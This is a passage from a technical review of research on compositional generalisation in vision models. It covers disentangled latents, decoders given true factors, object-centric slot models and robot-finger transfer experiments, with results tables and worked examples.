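| Missing range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The pattern was the same as before. Montero and colleagues suggest that representing factors separately may be necessary but not sufficient for generalising to new combinations, because a network also needs a way to combine the factors while keeping them independent.

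### Reading factors from unfamiliar pictures

Reconstruction tests the encoder and decoder together. Schott and colleagues had models predict the factors instead of reconstructing the image. They tested 17 approaches: four disentanglement methods, ten networks trained directly on labels, and three networks pretrained on ImageNet. For the disentanglement methods, they trained a nonlinear probe to predict the factors from the latents. They used dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot's finger) and CelebGlow (computer-generated faces that differ in smile, age and hair colour).

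For their composition test, Schott and colleagues allowed a dSprites picture into the training data only if its object was in the first 3 of 32 horizontal positions, the first 3 of 32 vertical positions or the first 4 of 40 rotations. The 74% of pictures that met none of these conditions formed the test set. For interpolation, they withheld values at regular intervals, and for extrapolation they withheld the highest values.

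They scored the predictions by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the factor)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than that.

| Pictures | Model | Random split | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3D Shapes | Ada-GVAE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
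| 3D Shapes | Convolutional network | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 3D Shapes | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| dSprites | Ada-GVAE | 0.87 | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| dSprites | Convolutional network | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| dSprites | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
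| MPI3D | Ada-GVAE | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| MPI3D | Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MPI3D | Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

A computer-rendered version of MPI3D gave similar results, so the low scores on MPI3D are not due to its use of real photographs. Built-in symmetry did not help consistently. A network equivariant to rotations of the picture scored 0.46 on new combinations in MPI3D but −0.09 on those in dSprites.

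To measure how far extrapolated predictions fell back towards the training average, Schott and colleagues computed the ratio

|prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|

Suppose the training sizes average 2 and the true size is 5. A prediction of 3.5 is 1.5 above the average, while the true size is 3 above it, so the ratio is 1.5/3 = 0.5. Most ratios were between 0 and 1, and the predictions mostly stayed within the training range. The models also made similar mistakes. On every dataset except the faces, the extrapolated predictions of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.57.

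A single unfamiliar factor did little harm to predictions of the others, although their accuracy varied much more than on the random split.

Unlike Montero and colleagues, Schott and colleagues found that more disentangled latents tended to give better predictions. The overall correlation was 0.63, though it varied between datasets and splits. But they measured disentanglement on test pictures as well as training pictures, so a high score may partly reflect how well the encoder kept the factors apart on unfamiliar pictures, which is close to what prediction accuracy measures. As a group, the disentanglement methods generalised worse than the networks trained directly on labels.

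### Simple probes and few labels

A readout trained on many labels can compensate for latents that are hard to use. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, therefore used linear probes trained on as few as 100 labels. They trained the encoders without labels on a random tenth of the images and tested the probes on feature combinations from the remaining images.

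A random split leaves only small gaps. A typical dSprites picture has eight neighbours that are one step away in position, rotation or size. Each neighbour has a 10% chance of being in the training data, so the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%. This makes the test more like the missing cell than the missing range.

Even so, stronger pressure towards disentanglement made the probes perform worse. The best setting was usually β = 0, which removes that pressure. Four common disentanglement scores, including the MIG, were not positively related to success on dSprites. Probes also tended to do better on the layers just before or after the latents than on the latents.

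Xu and colleagues had more success with a code modelled on language. The encoder writes a message of up to ten symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and the decoder reads the symbols in order before drawing the picture. Linear probes work poorly on the raw symbols, but the decoder also turns the message into a list of numbers. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, probes on those numbers did better than probes on any layer of the VAEs. Part of the advantage came from details of the messages, since results got worse when their length was fixed and the symbols were chosen without randomness. This is some evidence that structure can help without separate axes, although the model with the language-like code also used recurrent layers where the VAEs used ordinary ones.

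By contrast, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found that accuracy on unseen combinations was generally poor but higher for models with better scores on most disentanglement metrics. Their test is like training a classifier on blue squares, blue circles and yellow squares, then showing it a yellow circle.

Lost information may explain part of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues varied disentanglement mainly by changing β, so their most disentangled models may also have lost the most information.

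In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced each latent coordinate with a vector of several numbers to give each factor more room. They adapted the training penalties to make the vectors independent of each other, and tested the models with Xu and colleagues' procedure and 500 labels. They used two familiar VAEs; SAE, which feeds its latents into successive layers of the decoder; and VCT, a transformer. VCT already used vectors, so they made a version with single numbers for comparison. The table shows results for new combinations in 3D Shapes.

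| Method | Disentanglement (DCI), single numbers | Disentanglement (DCI), vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 39% | 96% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 47% | 98% |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90% | 98% |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 58% | 80% |

Vectors improved accuracy every time, but not by improving disentanglement. For β-TCVAE, accuracy doubled while disentanglement halved. Yang and colleagues also tried repeating each number in an ordinary latent several times. This changed nothing, so the extra dimensions alone did not help the probe. However, a plain autoencoder with no disentanglement penalty also improved with a larger latent space. The simplest explanation is that vectors hold more information about the picture. Among vector-based models of the same kind, the more disentangled ones classified new combinations better but were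 no better at regression.

### Encoder errors and decoder errors

When a VAE draws an ellipse instead of a square, the encoder may have put the image in the wrong part of the latent space, or the decoder may have produced the wrong shape from a correct latent. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) set out to distinguish between these errors.

They again trained networks to copy one factor from one picture to another, and most of the latents were highly disentangled on the training pictures. They then looked at the latents of combinations left out of training: squares on the right in dSprites, oblong objects in half of the hues in 3D Shapes, and cylinders at certain heights in MPI3D. In dSprites and 3D Shapes, these latents had shifted towards those of familiar combinations and overlapped with them. The shift was smaller in MPI3D. The errors therefore began in the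 encoder.

But the encoder and decoder had trained together, so Montero and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether the decoder might have influenced what the encoder learned. In one, they trained encoders without a decoder to output the true factors, and found similar shifts for the missing combinations. In the other, they trained a complete network on all the pictures, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with the combinations missing. The errors still appeared, and they had to come from the encoder because the decoder had already learned to draw every combination.

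These experiments don't rule out the decoder as a cause of failure. In the 2021 study, a decoder failed even when given the correct factors. The encoder and decoder can fail separately, so fixing one may not be enough.

### Factors that affect the same pixels

In earlier research, a network with a different kind of decoder had placed circles correctly in the middle of the picture after training only on circles elsewhere. Montero and colleagues reproduced this result in 2022, then tested the network with two shapes. After training on triangles everywhere and squares everywhere except the middle, it did not place squares in the middle correctly.

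They suspected that the important difference was how the factors combine. In 3D Shapes, floor colour and wall colour affect separate parts of the picture. A network can identify the floor colour from the bottom and the wall colour from the top, and each part still looks familiar when the pairing is new. Shape and position, however, jointly determine the same pixels. If squares on the right were left out of training, a picture of one contains a pattern of pixels that no training picture contains, and the network has to infer how the two factors produced it.

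To test this idea, Montero and colleagues withheld certain pairings of floor and wall colour. The encoder now placed the missing combinations correctly in the latent space, and the decoder drew them correctly. The same happened in MPI3D when they withheld some shapes on one background colour. Two models with more elaborate designs failed on the harder problem of squares in the right half of dSprites images. One had discrete latents for properties such as shape, and the other learned a group of transformations from the data.

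In 3D Shapes, the missing colour pairings made up only about 6% of the pictures, and the missing oblong objects roughly twice as much. The smaller gap could explain the success with colour pairings, but Schott and colleagues' results make this unlikely. Their composition test on 3D Shapes withheld 68% of the pictures, yet most models scored close to 1. The withheld combinations involved the floor, wall and object colours and the camera angle. On dSprites and MPI3D, they involved positions, which affect the same pixels, and scores were much lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap isn't all that matters.

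### A new test with labels for every factor

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets labelled for every relevant factor. They graded the tests by c, the smallest number of factor values that a test picture may share with its most similar training picture.

Suppose the factors are size, colour and shape, and the test picture shows a small blue cube. With c = 2, the training data contain a picture that matches it in two factors, such as a small blue ball. With c = 1, the closest training picture may match it in only one, so even "small and blue" can be a new pairing. The c = 1 case resembles the test with squares on the right. With c = 0, some values can be new, which is extrapolation.

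The distinction matters because a network can pass at c = 2 by treating "small and blue" as a single property, if that pair appeared in training, but it can't do this at c = 1. The results mostly matched the expected order of difficulty. Almost all models were perfect on familiar combinations, and none extrapolated properly. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most models were close to perfect at intermediate values of c but struggled at c = 1. Pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch.

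Fully separated networks, which have a different subnetwork for each factor, did best, beating the strongest ordinary architecture by about 21 percentage points on average. But they grow with every added factor, so Camposampiero and colleagues designed a smaller alternative, the attribute-invariant network. It is meant to keep the prediction of each factor the same when the other factors change. Each factor has its own first layer and final classifier, and all factors share the layers in between, so errors in predicting colour never change the first layer for shape.

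The table gives accuracy on new combinations for versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. A prediction counts as correct only if every factor is right, so a network that got each of four factors right 90% of the time, independently, would score about 66% (0.9⁴).

| | Ordinary network | Attribute-invariant network | Fully separated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra parameters | None | 6.4–16% | 300–600% |
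| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (rendered objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Across all six datasets, attribute-invariant networks gained about 23 percentage points over ordinary ones. They matched full separation on CLEVR but achieved less than half of its gain on MPI3D. They add few parameters, which suggests that the improvement comes from the separation and not from a larger network. The design mainly saves parameters rather than computation, because the shared layers process each factor's signal separately, so six factors require about six passes through them.

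Neither design guarantees that a prediction ignores the other factors. If all the squares in the training data are on the left, even a subnetwork devoted to shape can learn to use position as a clue, because doing so doesn't conflict with its training labels.

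## Decoders that are given perfectly separated latents

If a decoder receives the true factors directly, a bad encoder can't be the cause of its mistakes. Ordinary decoders still fail on combinations missing from training, because they mix the factors again in their later layers. Decoders succeed when their architecture or training data provide the right rule for putting the parts of a picture together. Models that give each object its own latents have part of this rule built in. They often handle new combinations better than ordinary models, but have trouble when a new combination creates unfamiliar details within a single object.

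### Drawing a dot at given coordinates

In 2021, a decoder given the true factors of dSprites pictures still couldn't draw squares on the right. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler task to find out why. A network receives x and y coordinates on separate inputs, so the latents are perfectly separated from the start. It has to draw a blurred dot at that position in an N by N greyscale image. In one version, 28 units encode x and 28 encode y, and four convolutional layers turn these 56 numbers into a picture of 28 by 28 pixels.

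The training pictures include dots everywhere except in one square region, in the centre or a corner. Every value of x and every value of y still appears in training. The network draws the familiar dots accurately, but in most of the missing region it draws several dots instead of one. It does a little better near the edge of the region, where a new dot overlaps familiar ones. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding the coordinates, including just two units whose activity rises with x and y, but all failed. Fully connected networks failed too.

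The extra dots follow a pattern. Suppose the missing square runs from 10 to 18 in both directions, and the network has to draw a dot at (14, 14). The training pictures include dots at (14, 8) and (14, 20), which have the right x, and at (8, 14) and (20, 14), which have the right y. The network superposes pictures like these. If D(x, y) is its output, then in the missing region

D(x, y) ≈ D(x, ȳ) + D(x̄, y)

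where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the training inputs. The output is roughly what the network draws for the right x and no particular y, plus what it draws for the right y and no particular x. A correct dot has to match both coordinates, while this sum consists of pictures that each match only one. Training doesn't correct the mistake, because no training picture has a dot in the missing region.

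The same thing can happen with a single factor. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees.

### Measuring how the coordinates mix

To see where the separation breaks down, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's activations respond to small changes in x and y. They used the same JᵀJ construction as the pull-back metric, but applied it to every layer. Let a be the list of activations in a layer. Then

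g_xx = ‖∂a/∂x‖², g_yy = ‖∂a/∂y‖², g_xy = (∂a/∂x) · (∂a/∂y)

and the factorisation score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|)

If a small step in x changes the activations by (1, 0) and an equal step in y changes them by (0, 1), then g_xy is 0 and the score is 1. If the step in y changes them by (0.6, 0.8) instead, g_xy is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. The score is lowest, at 0.5, when both steps change the activations identically.

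A second measure, √(g_xx g_yy − g_xy²), gives the area that a small square of positions covers in activation space. It shows where a layer stretches or squeezes the grid of positions.

The factorisation score and the accuracy of linear probes for x and y both fell gradually from layer to layer. The stretching became more uneven with depth, especially in the missing region. The task doesn't require these changes, because moving a round dot sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in perpendicular directions. A decoder that drew every dot correctly would therefore score 1 at its output, with equal stretching everywhere except near the edges of the picture.

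These measurements show that mixing accompanies the failure, but not that it is the whole cause. Fully connected networks distorted the missing region in the opposite way to convolutional ones and also failed. In the rotated-digit experiment, plots of the activations showed no strong distortion in any layer, yet the network blended memorised pictures.

### Drawing each coordinate separately

Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the network draw dots in the missing region. The first changes the architecture. Each possible value of x gets its own map of N by N numbers, as does each value of y, and later layers combine the two maps into a picture. The network builds each map W from simple patterns:

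W = λ₁v₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂u₂ᵀ + …

Each term is the product of a column of numbers v and a row of numbers u, with strength λ. A vertical stripe at x = 14 needs only one term: u has a peak at position 14 and v is the same in every row. Two penalties push the maps towards such stripes. The first is the entropy of the strengths,

−η₁ Σ pₙ ln pₙ, with pₙ = λₙ² / Σ λₘ²

where η₁ sets its weight. The sum is zero if a map uses a single term and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if it uses two equally, so the penalty favours maps with few terms. The second penalises the variance of the numbers within each v and u, which discourages the network from memorising individual positions.

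With separate maps but no penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest in the missing region. Adding only the entropy penalty helped slightly. Adding only the variance penalty greatly reduced the error in the missing region but increased it on familiar positions. With both penalties, the network had its lowest error in the missing region and still drew familiar dots well.

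The entropy penalty might do so little by itself because it doesn't penalise a gap where a stripe crosses the missing region. A stripe with such a gap still needs only one term, since v can be 1 in the familiar rows and 0 in the others, so its entropy penalty is zero. Its variance penalty is not zero, so adding that penalty favours filling the gap. The network therefore gets considerable help from penalties that suit this particular task.

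The second remedy keeps the architecture the same and adds pictures of single stripes to the training data. These are N vertical stripes, which each show only a value of x, and N horizontal stripes, which each show only a value of y. A network trained only on stripes combines two coordinates into a cross. If the training data also includes some dots from outside the missing region, the network learns to draw only the intersection, even inside the missing region. Units in the early layers respond to stripes, and units in later layers respond to dots.

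To place dots with 90% accuracy in pictures of width N, a network trained only on dots needed a number of training pictures that grew roughly as N³. When stripes were added to the training data, it needed about 2N stripes and 7N dots. For N = 28, that is 56 stripes and about 196 dots. Doubling the width multiplies the number of training pictures needed by about eight without stripes and by two with them.

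Both remedies make the network draw each coordinate as an image before combining the images. Liang and colleagues describe their task as a toy and don't claim that the remedies work everywhere. A dot's coordinates are easy to draw as stripes, but it is hard to say what picture would show an object's shape without its size. It is not known whether large image generators or transformers need similar help.

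### When a decoder must generalise

Other researchers have worked out conditions under which a decoder is certain to draw new combinations correctly. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that draw each part of a scene separately and add up the results:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

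Here z₁ and z₂ are groups of latents, such as the positions of two balls. Suppose the training pictures never show both balls high up. For an additive decoder, three familiar pictures determine the missing one:

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low)

The first two pictures on the right each contain one high ball and one low ball, and subtracting the third removes the two low balls. An ordinary decoder doesn't have to satisfy this equation. Even if its latents are perfectly separated, it can reproduce all the familiar pictures and draw anything for the missing one. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that disentanglement alone is not enough for this kind of generalisation.

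The additive rule has to apply to the right parts, though. If z₁ and z₂ are the x and y coordinates of a single dot, the same equation gives two dots in the wrong places and subtracts a third. This resembles the mistake that Liang's networks made. The brightness of a blurred dot is a product of a function of x and a function of y, so the correct rule multiplies and divides:

f(x₁, y₁) = f(x₁, y₀) · f(x₀, y₁) / f(x₀, y₀)

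The theory covers this case too if the rule is known in advance, since taking logarithms turns products into sums.

An additive decoder can also find the separate parts without being told them. Lachapelle and colleagues avoid the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues by restricting how pictures arise from factors. They prove that exact reconstruction of the training pictures recovers each part's latents, up to relabelling and invertible changes within each part, if these conditions hold:

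- The true process and the learned decoder are both additive and smooth.
- Each part affects the picture in a sufficiently nonlinear way.
- The training combinations form one connected region.
- Different latents for a part always produce different images of it.

The factors may be correlated. The nonlinearity condition is necessary because a linear decoder stays additive when its latents are rotated, so nothing would distinguish the true latents from a mixture of them.

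Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with pictures of two balls. The table shows how well the learned latents matched the true positions, where 100 is perfect. The first two rows use a different measure from the last two.

| Ball positions | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights vary, familiar combinations | 70.6 | 91.5 |
| Heights vary, both balls high (not in training) | 73.7 | 89.5 |
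| Both coordinates vary independently | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Both coordinates vary, with dependence | 78.1 | 99.9 |

The additive decoder also drew pictures with both balls high, which the ordinary decoder couldn't do. However, the dataset with freely moving balls left out every picture in which one ball hid part of another. Additive decoders can't represent such pictures, because the hidden part of a ball contributes nothing to the total.

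Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow more general rules, including one object covering another. Their decoder first draws each component separately, then combines the drawings with a known function C:

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

They prove that a model with the correct C generalises if the training data satisfy two main conditions. Every value of each component must appear somewhere in training. The pictures must also show each component fully, so every part of a background object has to be visible in at least one picture. If two objects always appear in nearly the same place, the front one hides the other and the second condition fails.

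In their experiment, decoders received the true position, shape, size and colour of two sprites. In the training pictures, one sprite always had its standard form while the other varied freely. An ordinary decoder had an R² of 0.948 on familiar combinations but −0.50 over all combinations. A decoder with the correct C scored 0.957 and 0.951 respectively. When the training pictures were a random sample of all combinations, the ordinary decoder scored 0.931, so it could draw the pictures but needed broader training data.

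### One set of latents per object

Object-centric models apply a similar idea to pictures with unlabelled parts. Their encoder divides a picture into patches and summarises them in a few vectors called slots. In Slot Attention, a common design, the slots compete for patches, so that each slot ideally represents one object. The same decoder then draws every slot, along with a mask that determines which pixels the slot fills.

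*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) proves that, under suitable assumptions about the scene, a decoder that draws each slot separately and adds up the images can recombine slots correctly. But the masks used in practice must add up to 1 at every pixel, so each slot's mask depends on all the others and the decoder is no longer strictly additive.

Slots separate objects from each other, but the slot for a red square may still mix its colour and shape. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) therefore tested a slot model on new combinations of properties and compared it with a Wasserstein autoencoder, which has no slots. The first test withheld half of the colours for oblong objects in 3D Shapes, and the second withheld half of the rotations of the heart in dSprites. The third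 used twelve pentominoes, shapes made of five equal squares, and withheld half of the rotations for four of them. In that test, a simplified model with a single slot for the foreground replaced the full slot model. The table gives the squared error per picture.

| Pictures | Slots, familiar | Slots, new | No slots, familiar | No slots, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 1.63 | 9.76 | 18.66 | 180.34 |
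| dSprites | 1.50 | 3.06 | 7.10 | 14.20 |
| Pentominoes | 1.11 | 2.15 | 5.30 | 10.55 |

The slot models had much lower errors throughout, including on familiar pictures. On 3D Shapes, the new combinations looked right. The hearts were in roughly the right orientation but visibly malformed. Montero and colleagues suggest that a heart at a new orientation contains details, such as the dip at the top, that no training picture shows at that orientation. The models successfully reconstructed pentominoes, which fits this explanation, because pentominoes consist only of straight edges and right angles, and the other shapes show these at every orientation. But the error roughly doubled on new combinations in both datasets, with or without slots, so the results are clearer evidence of better reconstruction overall than of better generalisation.

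The single-slot model could even draw three pentominoes it had never seen, with an error of 2.63. The error rose to 6.37 when six of the twelve shapes were missing from training. But a classifier trained on the model's latents identified the shape in 97.7% of familiar pictures and only 49.9% of the new combinations. A model can apparently draw the right edges and corners without representing shape in a way that carries over to another task. Montero and colleagues ran most of these tests with one random seed each.

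### Using the decoder to correct the encoder

A decoder that can draw new combinations is of little use for recognising them if the encoder still produces the wrong latents. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, argue that it is much easier to build the right structure into a decoder than into an encoder. For an additive decoder, the requirement is

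∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0

for any two latents z_k and z_l from different slots. In words, changing one slot has the same effect on the picture whatever the other slots contain. A designer can enforce this for every combination of slots, including new ones. The matching requirement for an encoder depends on the directions in which real pictures can vary around each point. For unfamiliar pictures those directions are unknown, so there is no general way to enforce it.

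The test images were photorealistic computer-generated pictures of animals, and an answer counted as correct only if it named both animals and the background. Three encoders trained from scratch scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations. On animals in front of new backgrounds, the two trained with labels scored below 0.01%, and the one trained as part of a VAE scored 7.9%. The measure is harsh, since an answer that gets only the background wrong still counts as wrong. On new pairings of animals and textures, the encoders scored between 53% and 65%. On new pairs of animals, which never overlapped in the picture, they scored at least 95.9%.

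Brady and colleagues then used the VAE's decoder in two ways. In replay, they shuffled slots between pictures, decoded the new combinations into pictures, and trained the encoder to recover the slots from them. For example, a penguin from a snowy picture could be placed in a desert from another. In search, they started from the encoder's latent for a new picture and adjusted it step by step until the decoder reproduced that picture.

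Replay raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 7.9% to 83.4%. A more flexible decoder, without the penalty on interactions between slots, still reached 78.5%, so the theoretical structure doesn't have to be enforced strictly. Having slots seems to matter more, since a convolutional autoencoder with one undivided latent gained much less from search than the slot model did.

Replay could not help with new textures because the slots held whole animals, with no separate texture to exchange. Search did improve those results, but it is slow, taking about 160 seconds for a batch of 32 pictures (750 steps at about 215 milliseconds each). Encoders pretrained on very large image collections also did well on the new combinations, so the decoder isn't strictly required, but it reduces the amount of data needed.

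### Answering questions about new objects

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots with the ordinary features of pretrained vision models. They generated scenes of several objects and withheld 20% of the possible property combinations, such as a particular shape, size and material. A transformer answered questions about pictures of the withheld objects. It received either 256 feature vectors from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, or seven slots derived from those vectors. The "hard" training sets contained roughly a quarter as many kinds of object as the "easy" ones, but the same number of pictures. The table gives accuracy on the withheld objects.

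| Pictures | Layers in transformer | Features, easy | Slots, easy | Features, hard | Slots, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 2 | 69.5% | 76.5% | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| CLEVRTex | 5 | 85.4% | 82.5% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
| Super-CLEVR | 2 | 60.9% | 60.6% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| Super-CLEVR | 5 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| MOVi-C | 2 | 57.5% | 58.5% | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| MOVi-C | 5 | 60.0% | 59.2% | 54.0% | 54.0% |

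Slots clearly helped the smaller transformer on CLEVRTex. With the larger one, they did slightly worse on the easy sets and about equally well on the hard ones. When Kapl and colleagues reduced the features to seven vectors by ordinary clustering, accuracy was lower than with slots in every case, so the advantage of slots is not only that seven vectors are easier to process than 256. Slots also needed fewer training images and less computation in the transformer.

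Another transformer received the true properties of every object instead of features or slots. With enough layers, it answered questions about familiar kinds of object almost perfectly, but its accuracy on objects withheld from training fell markedly when training covered fewer kinds. As with the dot-drawing networks, the later layers did not necessarily use the inputs separately, even though the inputs were correct and separate.

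### Binding values to roles

Slots keep objects apart, but a network can also keep the properties within each object apart. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, do this with an older scheme called a tensor product representation. It describes an object by roles, such as colour and shape, and by the values that fill them:

O = r_colour ⊗ f_red + r_shape ⊗ f_square

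Each r and f is a vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other to form a table. If r_colour = (1, 0) and r_shape = (0, 1), the table for a red square has the vector for red as its first row and the vector for square as its second. Multiplying the table by r_colour returns exactly the vector for red, whatever the shape.

The network's attention mechanism works directly on these tables:

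1. Find the objects whose value for a chosen role matches a query, such as those whose colour is yellow.
2. Extract the value of another role from them, such as their shape.
3. Transform that value with a learned matrix and attach it to a role in the output.

The task was to copy one factor from one object to another, as in the earlier dSprites experiments. In three separate tests, the training data left out red squares, squares on one side of the picture, or large objects on one side. One layer of this mechanism had a lower error in all three than either one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network. Its error was also lower when the objects' descriptions included an extra component that mixed two factors, such as shape and colour.

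The task suits the mechanism unusually well, since the mechanism's operation is almost exactly to replace the value of one role. The network also received the true factors and produced another list of factors, so it never had to process or generate an image. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz note that the advantage might not persist in networks with several layers.

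## Robot tasks moved from simulation to new settings

A model that uses a latent space can fail on new images because the encoder maps them to the wrong latents, or because the predictor makes errors on latents its training didn't cover. Two studies of a robot finger and a cube tested these problems separately. Disentangled latents helped simple predictors when the encoder's training had covered the images but the predictor's had not. When the encoder's training hadn't covered them either, disentanglement hardly mattered, and adding noise to the encoder's training images helped much more. For agents that learned to move the finger by trial and error, disentanglement had no clear benefit beyond making the necessary information readable.

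### A finger, a cube and a million pictures

*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset closer to real robotics than dSprites or 3D Shapes. It contains one million simulated images of a three-jointed robot finger and a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. Seven factors vary: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The dataset also includes 1,809 photographs of the real robot, labelled with the same factors.

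The factors are not independent. Their values could form about 2.9 billion combinations, but only 1.52 billion are physically possible, because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor. Knowing the fingertip's position therefore narrows down where the cube can be.

Dittadi and colleagues trained 1,080 VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. The usual small network never captured all seven factors, so they used a much deeper one. Only training on pairs produced highly disentangled latents, and 29% of the models trained this way had a DCI score above 0.99. When they changed one coordinate at a time in highly disentangled models, some of the decoded images showed the fingertip inside the cube, which the training data could not contain.

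### Images new to the predictor or to the encoder

Dittadi and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained a separate predictor for each factor, using either boosted trees or a small neural network. They measured the average error on every factor except colour.

| Shift | Encoder trained on | Predictor trained on | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | Eight cube colours | One or four of the eight | The rest of the eight |
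| Encoder too, simulated | Eight cube colours | All eight | Four new colours |
| Encoder too, real | Simulated images | Simulated images | Photographs |

When the colours were new only to the predictor, more disentangled latents gave lower errors. The correlation was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks, which benefited mainly from nearly perfect disentanglement. The correlation weakened even for trees when the colours were new to the encoder, and it was minor at best on photographs.

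### Why the encoder's training data matter

Suppose a decision tree has to predict the cube's position x from the output of a disentangled encoder, which gives z₁ = x and z₂ = h, where h is the cube's hue. If the tree is trained only on red cubes, with h = 0, then z₂ never changes and the tree does not use it. The tree predicts x from z₁ alone, so it still works when the cube is green.

Now rotate the latents by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example with colour and size:

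u₁ = (x + h)/√2 and u₂ = (h − x)/√2

For red cubes, √2 · u₁ equals x, so a tree can fit the training data using u₁ alone. For a cube with h = 1, the same rule gives x + 1 instead of x. The correct rule, (u₁ − u₂)/√2, fits the red cubes equally well, so the training data provides no basis for choosing it.

A linear predictor trained with a small penalty on squared weights would still learn the correct rule, because that rule's squared weights add up to 1 instead of 2. This is consistent with the weaker correlation for neural networks, although real encoders can mix factors in more complicated ways than a rotation.

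The advantage of the disentangled code depends on z₁ still encoding position, which training can enforce only for colours in the encoder's training data. If the encoder outputs z₁ = x + 0.5 for an unfamiliar colour, where x is the true position, a predictor that correctly ignores z₂ is still wrong by 0.5. A disentanglement score computed on familiar images cannot reveal this error.

### What helped on photographs

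Half of the encoders had trained on images with added noise. The added noise significantly reduced errors whenever the test images were new to the encoder, but made no difference when they were new only to the predictor. For encoders trained with noise, the average error for the cube's position in photographs was below 5% of its range along each axis.

Some of the noise was fine grain, and the rest was broad light and dark patches that Dittadi and colleagues designed by eye to resemble the lighting in the photographs. The encoders had therefore trained on a rough imitation of the change they were later tested on, and another kind of noise might have helped less.

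The success on photographs is harder to attribute to training on pairs, which was necessary for high disentanglement, because disentanglement had little to do with the errors on photographs. Training on pairs did make it easier to choose an encoder for new colours that the encoder had seen in its own training, because low reconstruction error again went with high disentanglement.

### Agents that reach and push

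Predicting a cube's position is simpler than moving the robot to reach or push it. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) used the same robot for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The agent's policy is the network that chooses its actions. One task was to reach a cube at a random position, and the other to push a cube to a target.

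The study used 240 encoders, half of them trained on pairs, and 11,520 policies. Each policy received ten latent coordinates from a frozen encoder. It also received the joint angles and velocities directly, so it needed the latents mainly to locate the cube. The policies trained with four of the eight colours used to train the encoders.

Träuble and colleagues looked for properties of the encoders that predicted the policies' success. One was how accurately a small network could read the factors from familiar images. Another, which they called a generalisation score, was how accurate such readouts were under the same kind of shift the policy would face. The table gives rank correlations with the reward of fully trained reaching policies.

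| Property of the encoder | Colours new to the policy only | Colours new to the encoder too |
|---|---|---|
| Readout accuracy, familiar images | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Disentanglement (DCI) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Disentanglement (MIG) | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Readout accuracy, colours new to the encoder | 0.03 | 0.80 |

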